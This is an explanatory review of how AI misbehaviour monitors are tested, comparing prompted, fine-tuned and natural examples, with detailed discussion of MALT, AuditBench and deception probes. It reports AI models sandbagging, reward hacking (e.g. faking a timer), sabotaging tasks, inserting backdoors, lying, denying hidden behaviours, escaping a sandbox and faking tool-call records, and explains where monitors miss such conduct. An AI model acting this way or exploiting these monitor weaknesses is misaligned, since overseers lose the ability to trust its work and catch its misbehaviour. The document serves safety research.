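# Prompted and Fine-Tuned Misbehaving Models as Test Cases for AI Monitors

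## What a monitor test measures and where its examples come from

A monitor is a system that reads an AI model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity and flags misbehaviour. AI companies increasingly run their models as agents, which work through long tasks on their own by running commands, editing files and calling other software. An agent produces far more text than a team of people could check, so a monitor reads it first and passes suspicious records to a person or a stronger model. Much of this agent work happens inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about placing independent evaluators within AI companies, notes that internal agents may run with fewer guardrails than public products and may be able to access model weights and production code and launch training runs.

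Testing a monitor requires two sets of transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. Positive examples contain the misbehaviour that the monitor should flag, and benign examples do not. Benign examples are easy to collect from ordinary use. Positive examples are harder to get, and researchers mostly produce them by telling a model to misbehave or by training one to. The two methods may give different results for the same monitor, and a common worry is that telling a model to misbehave makes the monitor look better than it is.

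### Three kinds of monitor

The most widely used monitor is another language model with a prompt, and Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a monitor as that pair in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. Their monitor reads the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the results, then writes out its reasoning and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They asked for a score because a yes-or-no verdict did significantly worse when false alarms had to stay rare. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe a similar monitor for detecting lies, built at the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.5 Pro read a transcript and rated its confidence that the model in it had lied from 0 to 10, and they counted 8 or more as a lie.

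Such a monitor may or may not have access to the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that access to reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers this kind of oversight an important part of its safety strategy. Storf and colleagues deliberately withheld the reasoning, on the grounds that it can misrepresent how the model reached its decision, can become illegible, and may not exist in future models.

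An activation probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. These are the long lists of numbers that the model computes at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses probes that label an example honest or deceptive. To build one of their two probes, Cooney and colleagues paired statements of fact with system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that called for either honesty or deception. They recorded the activations at one layer over the last five tokens and fitted a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe scores a new answer by averaging its scores for the answer's tokens. For their other probe, the tester follows the answer with the question "did you lie in the last message?" and the probe scores the activations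 at the model's yes or no.

The third kind is a classifier on answer probabilities, which needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations. After the model makes its statement, the tester asks it 50 fixed, unrelated yes-or-no questions. For each question, the tester calculates the difference between the log probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". The 50 differences go into a logistic classifier, a standard statistical model for sorting cases into two groups. The method assumes that a model that has just lied will answer unrelated questions in a recognisably different pattern.

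Cooney and colleagues trained both probes and the answer-probability classifier on lies they had prompted models to tell. So the source of the examples can matter both in training a detector (the usual word for a monitor that looks for lies) and in testing it.

### The measures

Suppose a monitor gives suspicion scores to ten transcripts. The five positive examples score 10, 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five benign ones score 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. Nothing counts as flagged until the tester picks a threshold. At a threshold of 6 the monitor flags four of the five positive examples, which makes its catch rate 80% and its miss rate 20%; the two always sum to 100%. It also flags one of the five benign examples, for a false positive rate of 20%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the catch rate and the share of benign examples correctly passed, here the mean of 80% and 80%. Other thresholds give other numbers:

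| Flag scores of | Catch rate | Miss rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 60% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| 6 or more | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 or more | 100% | 0% | 60% | 70% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one positive and one benign example in which the positive example scores higher. Here that happens in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

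A monitor can have a high AUROC and a low balanced accuracy. If the tester sets the threshold above 10, the monitor flags nothing and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing, while its AUROC is still 0.84. A balanced accuracy near 50% may therefore mean that a detector has no signal, or only that the tester chose a bad threshold.

AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it gives credit for good ranking at thresholds that raise too many false alarms to be usable. Storf and colleagues dealt with this by counting only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is below 20%, but even 20% is high for a monitor that reads thousands of transcripts a day. Because misbehaviour is rare, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If 10 out of 10,000 transcripts are bad, a monitor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false positive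 rate raises 8 real alarms and about 500 false ones. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports a measured example, a probe for calls in which an AI agent leaks information. At a threshold that flags 5% of benign control calls, the probe catches most of the leaks, but only 24% of the calls it flags are leaks.

Lowering one of a monitor's error rates usually raises the other. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 items and found that models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false positive rates (a correlation of −0.54). A catch rate means little without the false positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%.

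### Where the positive examples come from

Prompted misbehaviour comes from an otherwise unchanged model instructed to misbehave. In the test set that Storf and colleagues used, an agent gets an ordinary task, such as adding storage to a cloud system, and a secret second one, such as inserting a backdoor with administrator rights. They delete the secret instruction from the transcript before giving it to the monitor, so the monitor must detect the misbehaviour from the agent's actions alone.

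Fine-tuned misbehaviour needs no instruction, because further training has put the behaviour into the model's weights. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately given an undesirable property in order to study it. One of the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained treats the user as a woman, choosing feminine word endings when it translates into French, but denies having information about the user's gender when asked.

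An optimised attack is a positive example that somebody has selected or trained to be hard for a monitor to flag. It can start from a prompt or from fine-tuning. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how Anthropic prompted a model to rewrite its detected cheating over several rounds while looking at the monitor's reasoning. Most prompted and fine-tuned examples have not been optimised against a monitor.

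The remaining source is natural misbehaviour, which nobody instructed or deliberately trained. It is the best material to test on, but there has been too little of it. Storf and colleagues note that frontier models rarely scheme (covertly pursue goals of their own) without prompting. Searches find milder misbehaviour. METR searched its own evaluation runs to build a dataset called MALT, and describes the natural examples it found as few and lacking in diversity. Cooney and colleagues worry most about highly capable misaligned models, and they have no examples of these.

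The supply has grown since. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal tests escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and the research group Redwood Research then reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts. But because these transcripts come from one incident, they give testers many variations on a single kind of misbehaviour. The records were also damaged. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing, and that in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed, the agents had used techniques to fake their tool calls, so the record no longer matched what they had done.

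Smith and colleagues argue that apparent deception in the wild is often at least as hard to label as constructed deception, because there are more rival explanations for what the model did. Natural examples are also biased, because a transcript is counted as a positive example only after somebody notices something wrong with it. This leaves out the cases people miss, which are the ones a better monitor should catch. Natural examples can supplement a test, but so far they have not been enough on their own.

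### A catch rate belongs to a mix of examples

Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% for its monitors. In a separate test on known reward hacks (ways of scoring well on a task without doing it), it found that its training monitors reliably detected about 90%. Both figures appear in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and neither is a property of a monitor alone. Each is an average over whatever examples went into the test:

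overall catch rate = sum over all types of (share of that type × catch rate on that type)

A hypothetical monitor catches 90% of blunt misbehaviour and 30% of subtle misbehaviour. On a test set that is 90% blunt, it scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. On a set that is only 20% blunt, it scores 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. The score halves even though the monitor and its threshold are the same in both tests.

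The mix can also change which monitor looks best. Suppose a second monitor catches 70% of both types. It scores 70% on either set, which is 14 points below the first monitor on the blunt set and 28 points above it on the subtle one. A company that chose its monitor using the blunt set would pick the one that is worse at catching subtle misbehaviour, and could not tell this from the overall scores.

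Switching to balanced accuracy or AUROC does not solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy partly because it gives lies and honest answers equal weight, whatever their numbers in the test set. This corrects for the ratio of positive to benign examples, but not for the mix of types among the positives. With a false positive rate of 5%, the invented monitor would have a balanced accuracy of 89.5% on the first set and 68.5% on the second. AUROC also depends on this mix. If the benign examples stay fixed, the AUROC on a mixed set is the average of the AUROCs on the separate types, weighted by each type's share of the positive examples.

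Catch rates differ between types of misbehaviour in practice. AutoMonitor-Bench divides its items into violations of safety rules or permissions (39%), sycophancy and bias, where a cue in the prompt leads the model towards a wrong answer (32%), and specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole in the task (29%). Yang and colleagues found the violations easiest to detect, while miss rates on sycophancy and bias stayed high. The benchmark's overall miss rate therefore depends on this split, which came from how they built the set. Nobody knows the corresponding shares for a deployed model, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure them directly, because missed misbehaviour is not counted.

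### The overestimation argument

The worry about prompted examples is largely about this mix. Cooney and colleagues raise a version of this worry when they say that a lie detector that works on prompted lies may not work on lies instilled by training. According to the more general overestimation argument, prompted examples make a monitor's measured catch rate higher than its catch rate against subtler misbehaviour that a model has internalised. The argument has four premises.

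1. Prompted examples are blunter than natural misbehaviour, or they carry artefacts. An artefact is a feature that comes from how somebody made the example and that natural misbehaviour would lack, such as a remark in the chain of thought about having been told to cheat.
2. Monitors score higher because of this. The bluntness or the artefact is what raises the catch rate.
3. Fine-tuned examples lack these features, since there is no instruction for the model to follow clumsily or to mention.
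4. Scores on fine-tuned examples are therefore closer to what the monitor would achieve in deployment.

The premises need different evidence. A researcher can check the first and third by reading transcripts, without running a monitor. The second is a causal claim, and a lower score on a fine-tuned set does not establish it, because the sets being compared may also differ in their tasks, topics or label accuracy. The cleanest test would run one monitor on the same misbehaviour with and without the suspect feature. Testing the fourth premise requires a comparison that includes natural misbehaviour, which is the scarcest material.

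## How prompted misbehaviour is made and what traces it leaves

The first premise of the overestimation argument is that prompted examples are blunter than natural misbehaviour, or carry artefacts. Whether this is true of a given test set depends on how it was made. The usual procedure is to write an instruction, run the model, delete the instruction from the transcript, clean up the model's reasoning and check the label. Any of these steps can leave an artefact.

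### From instruction to labelled example

The instruction determines which misbehaviour the test set contains, and researchers sometimes deliberately choose something blatant. Storf and colleagues designed their secret tasks to be egregious so that nobody could confuse them with milder faults such as reward hacking. This makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier.

The model must also comply with the instruction. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, planned a set of examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but had to drop it because the models, from Google's Gemma 3 family, almost never complied. METR got one model to sandbag fairly easily, but had little success prompting models to reward hack. A prompted test set therefore overrepresents the misbehaviour that available models will produce on request, which may have little relation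 to what they would do unprompted.

The best-known artefact arises when the model is run. METR found that models often wrote in their reasoning that "the user" had told them to sabotage the task, which makes the sabotage easy to detect for a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

Deleting the instruction does not solve this. After Storf and colleagues cut the message containing the secret task, the transcript shows, for example, a request to add storage, followed by an agent that adds the storage and also creates a backdoor for no visible reason. A model that schemed without prompting would also have no instruction in its transcript, so the missing motive is not in itself an artefact. Later text that refers back to the deleted message is one. The agent's reasoning may mention "the criteria" when the transcript contains no criteria, or apply a rule with no apparent source. Storf and colleagues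 avoid most of this problem by withholding the reasoning from their monitor. Researchers who want the monitor to read the reasoning have to edit it, as METR did.

Researchers then have to check that the misbehaviour took place. Storf and colleagues did this by running code. For example, if the secret task was to disable a monitoring function, they executed the function at the end of the run to see whether it still worked. They discarded the runs in which an agent did not complete its secret task, about 49% of all runs with secret tasks. This could raise the catch rate, because an abandoned attempt may leave hardly any evidence in the agent's actions, while a finished backdoor always leaves some. It could also lower the catch rate, because botched attempts could be the easiest to notice. METR counts an attempt as a positive example whether or not it succeeds, so its catch rates do not measure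 quite the same thing.

Using a language model to check the labels has a more predictable effect. Storf and colleagues point out that filtering examples is much like monitoring them, so a filter and a monitor that read the same transcript are likely to miss the same cases. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 runs, and the filter fails to recognise 30 of them and discards them. If the monitor would also have missed those 30, and it catches 63 of the remaining 70, its measured catch rate is 90% when it should be 63%. This can happen even when the agent's misbehaviour is subtle. When Storf and colleagues filtered their synthetic training data, they told the filter which strategy the agent had been instructed to use, so it only had to confirm that the strategy was present.

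### How METR built MALT

METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) in October 2025 to find out whether the monitors it already used in its evaluations worked. The dataset has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Most are ordinary. Human reviewers confirmed that 1,014 are benign, and METR presumes that another 8,229 are too, with an expected label error of 6%.

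METR found the natural examples in existing runs by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and using a language model to classify some of the transcripts. People reviewed each reward-hacking run before METR included it. This produced 103 examples of reward hacking in 98 runs, since a few runs have two labels. METR also found 32 examples of models giving up with plenty of resources left, 15 of models reasoning about features of the task, and 34 of miscellaneous behaviour such as hardcoding a solution. It found no natural examples of the more severe kinds of sandbagging.

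So it prompted for them. METR listed ways in which a model might sandbag and wrote system prompts to bring each one about, which gave 1,505 runs:

- 445 of sabotage
- 419 of refusals, often with a legitimate-sounding excuse
- 268 of reasoning about what kind of task this is, and so how hard to try
- 223 of solving part of the problem and holding back the rest
- 150 of imitating a weaker model

All 1,505 come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. METR chose it because Anthropic's interface exposed the model's raw reasoning, and because it followed the sandbagging instructions far more consistently than the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models METR also tried.

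The system prompts told the model to make sure it was not caught in its code or its outputs. METR does not describe any similar instruction for the reasoning, and says it struggled to steer the models' chains of thought. As a result, the outputs may look innocent while the reasoning openly describes the deception. In one run, on a cryptography challenge, the model writes out a plan to discuss the wider security landscape and ask more questions while avoiding revealing the last character of the answer. In another, it resolves to act like a weaker model by showing confusion and making some reasoning errors.

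METR asked a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, to rewrite only the phrases in the reasoning that revealed that the original model had been instructed, and to otherwise keep the style and wording. In one transcript, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task", and every other character stayed the same.

This edit removes the reference to an order but still leaves a confession, arguably a worse one, because the reasoning now describes a model that wishes to do harm rather than one that is following instructions. Nobody knows whether a model that sabotaged its work unprompted would write such a sentence. If it would not, the edit has replaced one artefact with another that still makes the monitor's job easier.

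The editing was also incomplete. In a before-and-after pair that METR published, the model reasons that because the task is related to cybersecurity, it should give a wrong but plausible answer. Claude Sonnet 4 changed a later "supposed to" in the same passage but left this inference in. The edited transcript therefore shows the model applying a rule about cybersecurity tasks that appears nowhere else in it.

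METR ran the same editing on all the reasoning traces, including those from runs where nobody had told the model to misbehave, because a language model asked to make small edits may also change other things, such as punctuation or word choice. If only the prompted runs were edited, a classifier could learn to recognise the editor's style instead of the sandbagging. Editing every trace spreads these accidental changes over both groups. METR checked a hundred runs by hand and found no incorrect edits. The deliberate changes still appear only in the prompted runs, because a benign transcript has no instruction to cover up and so contains no sentence in which "I was told to" has become "I want to".

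There is a further mismatch that the editing could not fix, which is that the positive and benign examples come from different models.

| Part of MALT | Runs | Which models produced them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted sandbagging | 1,505 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet only |
| Natural reward hacking | 98 | Several; 44 runs are from OpenAI's o3 |
| Benign, reviewed | 1,014 | 988 from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4; none from Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
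| Benign, not reviewed | 8,229 | Many; 1,801 runs are from Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

METR reports its monitor results on the reviewed transcripts, so the sandbagging test compares one model's bad runs with other models' good runs. A probe or classifier trained on this data could score highly just by distinguishing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's writing from that of its successors. This danger is smaller for the monitors METR tested, which are prompted language models not trained on MALT. METR also found that telling the monitor which model had produced the transcript made no difference. Even so, the ranking will shift if one model's ordinary style looks slightly more suspicious than another's, and we can't tell from these results in which direction.

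### What the monitor scores on MALT can settle

For each test, METR split the transcript into chunks, repeated the first five messages in every chunk for context, and asked a language model to give a score from 0 to 10 and explain it. GPT-5 did best overall. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, which is about as many false alarms as METR's staff can review during an evaluation, the best catch rates were 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging.

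METR then hid the reasoning from the monitor. This made little difference for reward hacking, although only 45 of the 98 reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide. Detection of sandbagging got worse. METR calls the loss meaningful in one place and a slight dip in another, and attributes it to the fact that some sandbagging never shows up in the output. If a model reasons about whether to underperform and then submits an ordinary answer, the reasoning is the only evidence. The instruction to avoid getting caught probably contributed too, because it covered only the outputs, so models could still state the plan in their reasoning.

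Making the reasoning harder to read had less effect than removing it. METR had a language model rewrite the traces in four ways: as a summary, in vague and terse language, in a mixture of languages, and padded with irrelevant musings. The monitors scored about the same on all of these. But METR required the rewrites to preserve what the model had said about sabotage, so the test shows whether monitors can find such statements in text that is hard to read, not how they perform when the reasoning contains none.

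The monitors had another advantage. In its prompt for the sandbagging monitor, METR listed warning signs close to the behaviours it had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show. The list included imitating a weaker model, refusing for suspicious reasons, and reasoning about what performance level to aim for. A deployed monitor also gets a list, but nobody can ensure that a misbehaving model sticks to it.

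At first sight, the scores count against the overestimation argument, because the natural category scored higher than the prompted one. If prompting makes misbehaviour easier to catch, one would expect the reverse. But the two categories contain different behaviour. A model that reward hacks has to do something, such as changing the scoring script, and the evidence is in the code. Sandbagging consists of doing worse than one could, and from the outside it looks much like honest failure. The comparison that would test the argument holds the behaviour fixed and changes only its source, and MALT has no such pair:

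| | Natural | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | AUROC 0.96 | METR tried to prompt it, without much success |
| Sandbagging | A few mild cases, with no score of their own | AUROC 0.91, for a set that is nearly all prompted |

The scores of 0.96 and 0.91 neither support nor refute the argument, because they don't show how natural sandbagging would score, and no one has enough examples of it to find out. If it would score 0.80, prompting makes sandbagging look easier to catch than it is, and the argument is right. If it would score 0.95, the argument is wrong, at least for sandbagging.

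The natural runs show that misbehaviour can be blunt without any prompting. In one, an agent that had to make code run faster instead replaced the clock so that the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real time. It left a comment in the code describing this as a trick to shrink the time the scorer measured. Any human reader would call this misbehaviour obvious, but a monitor running on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0 and praised the agent's "valid algorithmic optimizations". However, METR found its natural examples by looking for strange scores and telltale words, so the collection favours runs where the misbehaviour is noticeable.

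METR's evaluation of GPT-5 provides a rough check of how well these monitors perform on natural reward hacking outside MALT. According to *EvilGenie* (2025), a paper on a separate reward-hacking benchmark, METR found that GPT-5 had reward hacked in 18 of 789 runs, and its monitor had a miss rate of 16.7% and a false positive rate of 4.6%. The monitor therefore missed 3 of the 18 cases and caught 83%, close to the 87% on MALT, though 18 cases are too few for a difference between the two rates to mean much. METR adds that the monitors missed a few obvious cases that it found by other methods, and there may have been others that no method found.

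Later work suggests that MALT is also hard compared with other available datasets. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets related to reward hacking and ran six language models as monitors on part of the collection. The four strongest models with results on every source were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE (another dataset of long transcripts in which agents use tools) than on the remaining sources, and their catch rates were about 25 to 28 points lower. The natural examples in MALT could explain some of this gap, but Quan and colleagues point out that the sources also differ in their tasks, length and tool use, and in how people checked the labels. For example, long transcripts full of tool calls may be harder to read.

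METR warns that the prompted examples in MALT are often obvious, that agents may be capable of subtler strategies, and that accuracy on MALT may overestimate how well monitors perform if models learn to hide their intentions better. It regards a strong score on MALT as neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. The people who made this judgement read a great many of the transcripts, so it deserves some weight as evidence that prompted misbehaviour is obvious. But METR did not measure how obvious it is, and had no natural sabotage to compare with the prompted kind.

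### What a probe learns from an instruction

Editing the transcript can hide an instruction from a monitor that reads text, but an activation probe uses the model's internal activations, which the instruction affects from the first word of the answer. Researchers have therefore studied how much a probe depends on the instructions used to produce its examples.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on pairs of instructions. In the standard pair, one system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researchers inserted the same factual statement as the model's answer under both prompts and recorded the activations. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not detect whether the statement turned out to be true. The probe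 learned to predict which prompt the model had received, the only difference between the two groups.

They trained 2,000 such probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer of the model and the choice of tokens. They scored each probe by its AUROC on a validation set built from three collections of honest and deceptive answers. An analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in scores goes with each factor, attributed 70.6% of the variance to the instructions. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained. When they repeated this on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

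The instructions explain 70% of the differences in performance between probes. The lay summary of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that published it in 2026, wrongly says that they explain 70% of the detector's performance. If all 2,000 probes had scored between 0.90 and 0.92, the instructions could have explained 70% of the differences and still hardly affected performance. The share also depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tried three layers but wrote 57 pairs of instructions, seven of which were controls about harmless behaviour such as joking. If the 2,000 probes included those trained on the controls, this would have raised the share for instructions, because there is no reason to expect a probe trained on jokes to detect lies.

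The finding shows that a probe trained on prompted examples depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. It cannot show that prompted test examples inflate scores, because the test examples stayed the same while the instructions used to produce the training examples changed.

The test results in the same paper are more relevant to bluntness. The probe with the standard pair scored an AUROC of 0.984 on a set in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie. On a set of lies told under pressure, for example by a model playing a company spokesperson with a reason to deny a fact, it scored 0.374. This is worse than chance, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more suspicious than lies. Even the best probe, with instructions chosen afterwards to suit this set, reached only 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that explicit orders to lie produce stereotyped patterns that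 even a generic probe can detect. In both sets the pressure to lie comes from the prompt, so how blunt an example is seems to depend a good deal on how blunt the prompt was. The sets also differ in subject, and the second has only about 200 answers, so one should not read too much into the size of the gap.

Kumar's experiment gets closer to what a probe is detecting. Kumar asked Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, once with a system prompt calling for honest answers and once with a prompt calling for false ones, and trained probes to tell the two apart. They did so almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.998 or more. But in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have given the right answer despite the order to lie. Kumar scored these separately from the verified lies:

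| Model | AUROC on verified lies | AUROC on answers that were correct anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

A lie detector should do badly on the second group, because those answers are true. The probe flagged them just as reliably, so it detects the presence of the deceptive prompt. Kumar notes that this could also be called detecting an intention to deceive, since the model may have meant to lie and failed. The model may also have only been playing a part. The identical scores fit detection of the prompt better, though they do not rule out detection of intention. Either way, there would be no such prompt for the probe to detect in deployment.

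The probe may partly be detecting writing style, since an order to lie may also change how the model writes. When Kumar told the 27B model to answer like a pirate, like a robot or in one of six other styles, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained on four of the styles scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that more varied training data solves most of the problem, but most of the recovery came from switching to a different layer of the model, where a probe without the extra training already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. Even a probe that works in every style may only have become better at recognising the deceptive prompt.

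Kumar's results are the clearest evidence that prompting leaves an artefact which a detector uses. They come from a single-author preprint on one family of models and concern only probes. A monitor that reads only an agent's actions has no access to the activations, and the results don't imply that its measured catch rate is inflated.

### Why researchers prompt anyway

Prompting is attractive mainly because it is cheap. A researcher can write a few paragraphs and apply them to hundreds of tasks without paying for a training run. Storf and colleagues collected 7,500 test transcripts in working software environments, half of them with a secret task. When a company releases a new model, the same instructions can produce new examples from it, if the model complies.

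Prompting also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so apart from its instructions, the model in the transcript is the one people use, with the same abilities and habits. Fine-tuning can unintentionally change these, and it can then be hard to tell whether a monitor has flagged the misbehaviour or a side effect of the training.

Prompting also works on the strongest models, which are most worth monitoring. Storf and colleagues drew their test transcripts in equal parts from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which were near the frontier in 2025. Their developers don't publish the weights, but anyone with access to the ordinary interface can give these models instructions. METR's difficulties with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen suggest that models that follow instructions more reliably are also easier to prompt into misbehaving, at least until their developers train them to refuse.

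Researchers can avoid several of the artefacts with little extra work. They can take the benign examples from the same model and tasks as the positive ones, so that only the instruction differs. MALT already contains 1,801 presumably benign runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reviewing a few hundred of them would make the comparison in the sandbagging test fairer. Testers can also report catch rates with and without the chain of thought, which shows how much a monitor relies on confessions.

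Bluntness is harder to deal with because its source is less clear. METR put only basic effort into its prompts, and thinks models could become much sneakier with better ones. Some of the bluntness of prompted examples may therefore come from the prompts people have written so far.

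## How misbehaviour is trained into models and what traces that leaves

The third premise of the overestimation argument is that fine-tuned examples lack the marks of an instruction. By definition, they don't contain the instruction itself. But researchers usually get the text for fine-tuning by prompting a language model, so the training can pass on some of the faults of prompted examples. It can also leave marks of its own.

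### Demonstrations, documents and denials

The most direct method is to fine-tune a model on transcripts in which an assistant shows the behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this method in *AuditBench* to build models for testing alignment auditing, in which an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model tries to find out. They wrote 14 hidden behaviours for PRISM-4, an invented model from a fictional company called Nexus Research. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Another hardcodes the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible and presents this as a complete solution.

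To generate the transcripts, the researchers instructed a version of Claude Sonnet to play PRISM-4, to show the behaviour where relevant and never to admit to it. A second model then talked to it in scenarios designed to elicit the behaviour clearly, and in some borderline scenarios where the behaviour should not appear. The researchers collected 3,000 of these conversations for each behaviour, added 3,000 ordinary ones so that the trained model would behave normally elsewhere, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the assistant's turns in all of them.

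The fine-tuned model thus imitates a prompted one. If the instruction made Claude exaggerate the behaviour, Llama learned the exaggerated version. This fine-tuning removes references to the instruction but gives no reason to expect subtler misbehaviour.

Demonstrations can also teach a narrower habit than the researcher wanted. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied a harmless behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a small model on boxed answers to maths questions, and it then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. When they put a sentence before each training answer saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. They can't explain why a neutral sentence that did not mention boxes also raised it, to 62.5%. A model organism trained only on demonstrations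 may therefore misbehave mainly in situations that resemble its training transcripts.

The alternative is to train on descriptions of the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents set in a fictional world where the behaviour is an established fact, and researchers fine-tune on these as ordinary text. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about evaluations in which testers had supposedly observed it in a fictional AI model called PRISM-4. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which also trains models on such documents, prints part of one, a letter to a customer who had disputed an invoice for writing done by PRISM-4. The documents only describe the behaviour, but a model trained on them shows it when a system prompt tells the model that it is PRISM-4. During testing, Sheshadri and colleagues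 gave all their models a system prompt that named the model and its maker but did not mention the behaviour.

After either kind of training, the models often admitted to their behaviour when asked. This makes an auditor's task trivial, and it would help a monitor as much as a remark in the model's reasoning about having been told to cheat. Anthropic had already dealt with this problem in one model, which it trained in 2025 to exploit biases in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective.

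Sheshadri and colleagues trained all their models not to confess. An automated questioner tried to extract confessions through direct questions, role play and prefills, which are opening words forced on the model's answer, such as the start of a passage about its secret goal. Another model then rewrote the confessions to remove the admissions. The milder version of the training fine-tuned the models on the rewritten answers. The stronger version, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Both versions included about a thousand demonstrations of the behaviour so that the models would not lose it while learning to deny it. Even the document-trained models therefore saw some demonstrations.

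Both versions made confessions much rarer, and KTO worked better. The models trained on documents still confessed more readily than the ones trained on transcripts.

### Which trained models are easiest to find out

AuditBench has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two levels of training against confessing. The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, talks to a model, writes 25,000 tokens of investigation and then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another language model judges whether any of the guesses is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with chat alone, and 16 more times with each of 12 additional tools.

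The training method strongly affected how often the investigator succeeded. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models trained on transcripts with KTO.

The best tool gives the model the beginnings of up to 100 pieces of raw text, without conversation formatting, and lets it continue them. With this tool, the investigator succeeded on document-trained models in 86.6% of runs after the milder training and 82.6% after KTO, probably because a model fine-tuned on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 is likely to write another one when given the start of a document. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. For a quick check of text completion outside the full investigation,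 Sheshadri and colleagues used the word "Dear" as the prompt, which seems well suited to a model trained on letters to people like Rodriguez.

Tools that read or alter a model's activations also helped only on the easiest group:

| Behaviour instilled with | Training against confessing | Success with activation tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) |
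| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | Milder | About the same |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

A tool can lower an investigating agent's success rate by distracting it. One tool steered the models towards honesty, but they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

The investigator's success rates can't be converted into catch rates for a monitor because, unlike a monitor, the investigator could ask any question and had to name an unknown behaviour. But they do show that a detection method can work well on one model organism because of how that model was trained, then fail on another that has the same hidden behaviour but was trained differently. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods produces models closest in difficulty to future frontier models, and that a benchmark built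 with only one method risks creating false confidence.

### Leaked training text and damaged models

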